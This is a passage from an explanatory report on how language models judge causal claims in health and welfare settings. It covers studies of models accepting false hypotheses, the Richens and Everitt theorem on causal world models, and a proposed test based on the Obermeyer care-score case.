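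Models also accept too many causal claims. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged 17 medical hypotheses, and each got between 9 and 14 right. Most accepted every true hypothesis, so their only mistakes were accepting false ones. The models typically cited more than 40 papers and web pages in support, many of them unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) found that three models inferred causes from evidence that supported none. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy when a policy had no effect or mixed effects.

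Agreement is a somewhat better sign that a causal claim is true than a model's own confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that causal links were more likely to be real when different prompts and models agreed on them. This helps rank claims, but it doesn't give the probability that any one of them is true. Models can also share a mistake because they trained on similar text or, as in Gao and Xiao's study, copied the same reports.

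### What the Richens and Everitt theorem implies

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however the agent was built or trained. The failures described above might seem to conflict with this result.

The changes they consider are interventions on single variables, such as forcing one to a particular value, and random mixtures of these. The proof works by finding the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Take a manager who has to decide whether to hold a hospital bed for a patient, where holding an unneeded bed is as bad as lacking a needed one. Suppose a share p of patients come from a district where nurses visit everyone, and the rest are certain to need a bed because they have surgery booked.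 If 22.5% of people need a bed when nurses visit everyone, the chance that a patient needs one is

0.225p + (1 − p).

This falls to 50% when p is about 64.5%, so a perfect manager stops holding beds at that point. Someone watching the manager could use that threshold to calculate the 22.5%, which is P(admission | do(visit)). With enough different mixtures, they could recover every causal relationship that affects the manager's success, except in rare special cases.

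Real agents aren't perfect, so a second theorem allows for some regret. The observer then recovers an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

None of this shows that a particular language model has a causal model of a welfare or health program. The theorem applies only to agents that already adapt well, and in the policy tests most models did badly when the setting changed the answer. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. If a city's records fit two explanations of why enrolled patients return to hospital, a model trained on them can't identify the true one. An agent's advice may also leave out knowledge that someone could extract from its decisions, as in Okumura's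 experiment.

The theorems also cover only decisions that don't affect the environment. They apply to holding a bed, which doesn't change who falls ill, but not to sending a nurse, which might. The authors expected to be able to remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". The other limits would remain even without this restriction.

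The result implies that an agent with a wrong causal model must go wrong under some change in conditions, so a buyer's test should change the conditions.

### Advice in actual use

Some clinicians already receive research news through a language model. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such newsletter, which summarizes randomized trials in general internal medicine from five major journals. Randomized trials are less prone to confounding, so the main risk is a summary that overstates the findings.

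Recommending a program based on a hospital's own records is much riskier. The benchmarks score only the model's answers, not what happens to patients or welfare claimants after a doctor or official acts on those answers. An agency could measure this by letting randomly chosen teams consult the model and comparing outcomes for the people they serve with outcomes for those served by other teams, as the Colorado trial did with its risk score.

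### A test built from a known failure

An easier first step is to give a model the data behind a known failure and see what it recommends. The artificial records that Obermeyer's team released would suit this test. The model would receive them with an ordinary request, such as "Build a score to choose 3% of patients for extra nursing care", and no mention of race, bias or causes. The test would show whether the model designs the score to predict spending or illness.

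A model may recognize the famous case, so the test should also include disguised versions. In one, a city might use past repair bills to judge which apartment buildings need urgent repairs, even though some landlords spend less on buildings in equally bad condition. Other versions should change the facts so that the right answer changes too.

| What the data contain | A good recommendation |
|---|---|
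| Bills understate disrepair in some districts, and inspection results are available | Rank buildings by the inspection results |
| Bills reflect disrepair equally well everywhere | Use the bills |
| Bills are the only measure available | Say that they may mislead, and inspect a random sample first |

The second row detects a model that objects to every proxy, which Okumura's scenarios could not do. A program could score the recommendations by how many of the worst buildings each one selected, under rules fixed before the test, as Liu and Yang did in their audit. Testers should also ask the model for its confidence, so they can compare it with its success rate. If the model fails, they can add hints one at a time to learn how much help it needs.

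A tester could also show a model the 38-point fall in hospital admissions among Camden's patients, leave out the control group, and ask whether to expand the program. A good answer would include the question of how similar patients fared without the program.

The test would need many different data sets, because repeating the same one adds little. In Liu and Yang's audit, all three runs on each flawed model agreed on whether they found the planted flaw. Even a model that made no mistakes on 20 separate data sets could have a true failure rate of up to about 17%.
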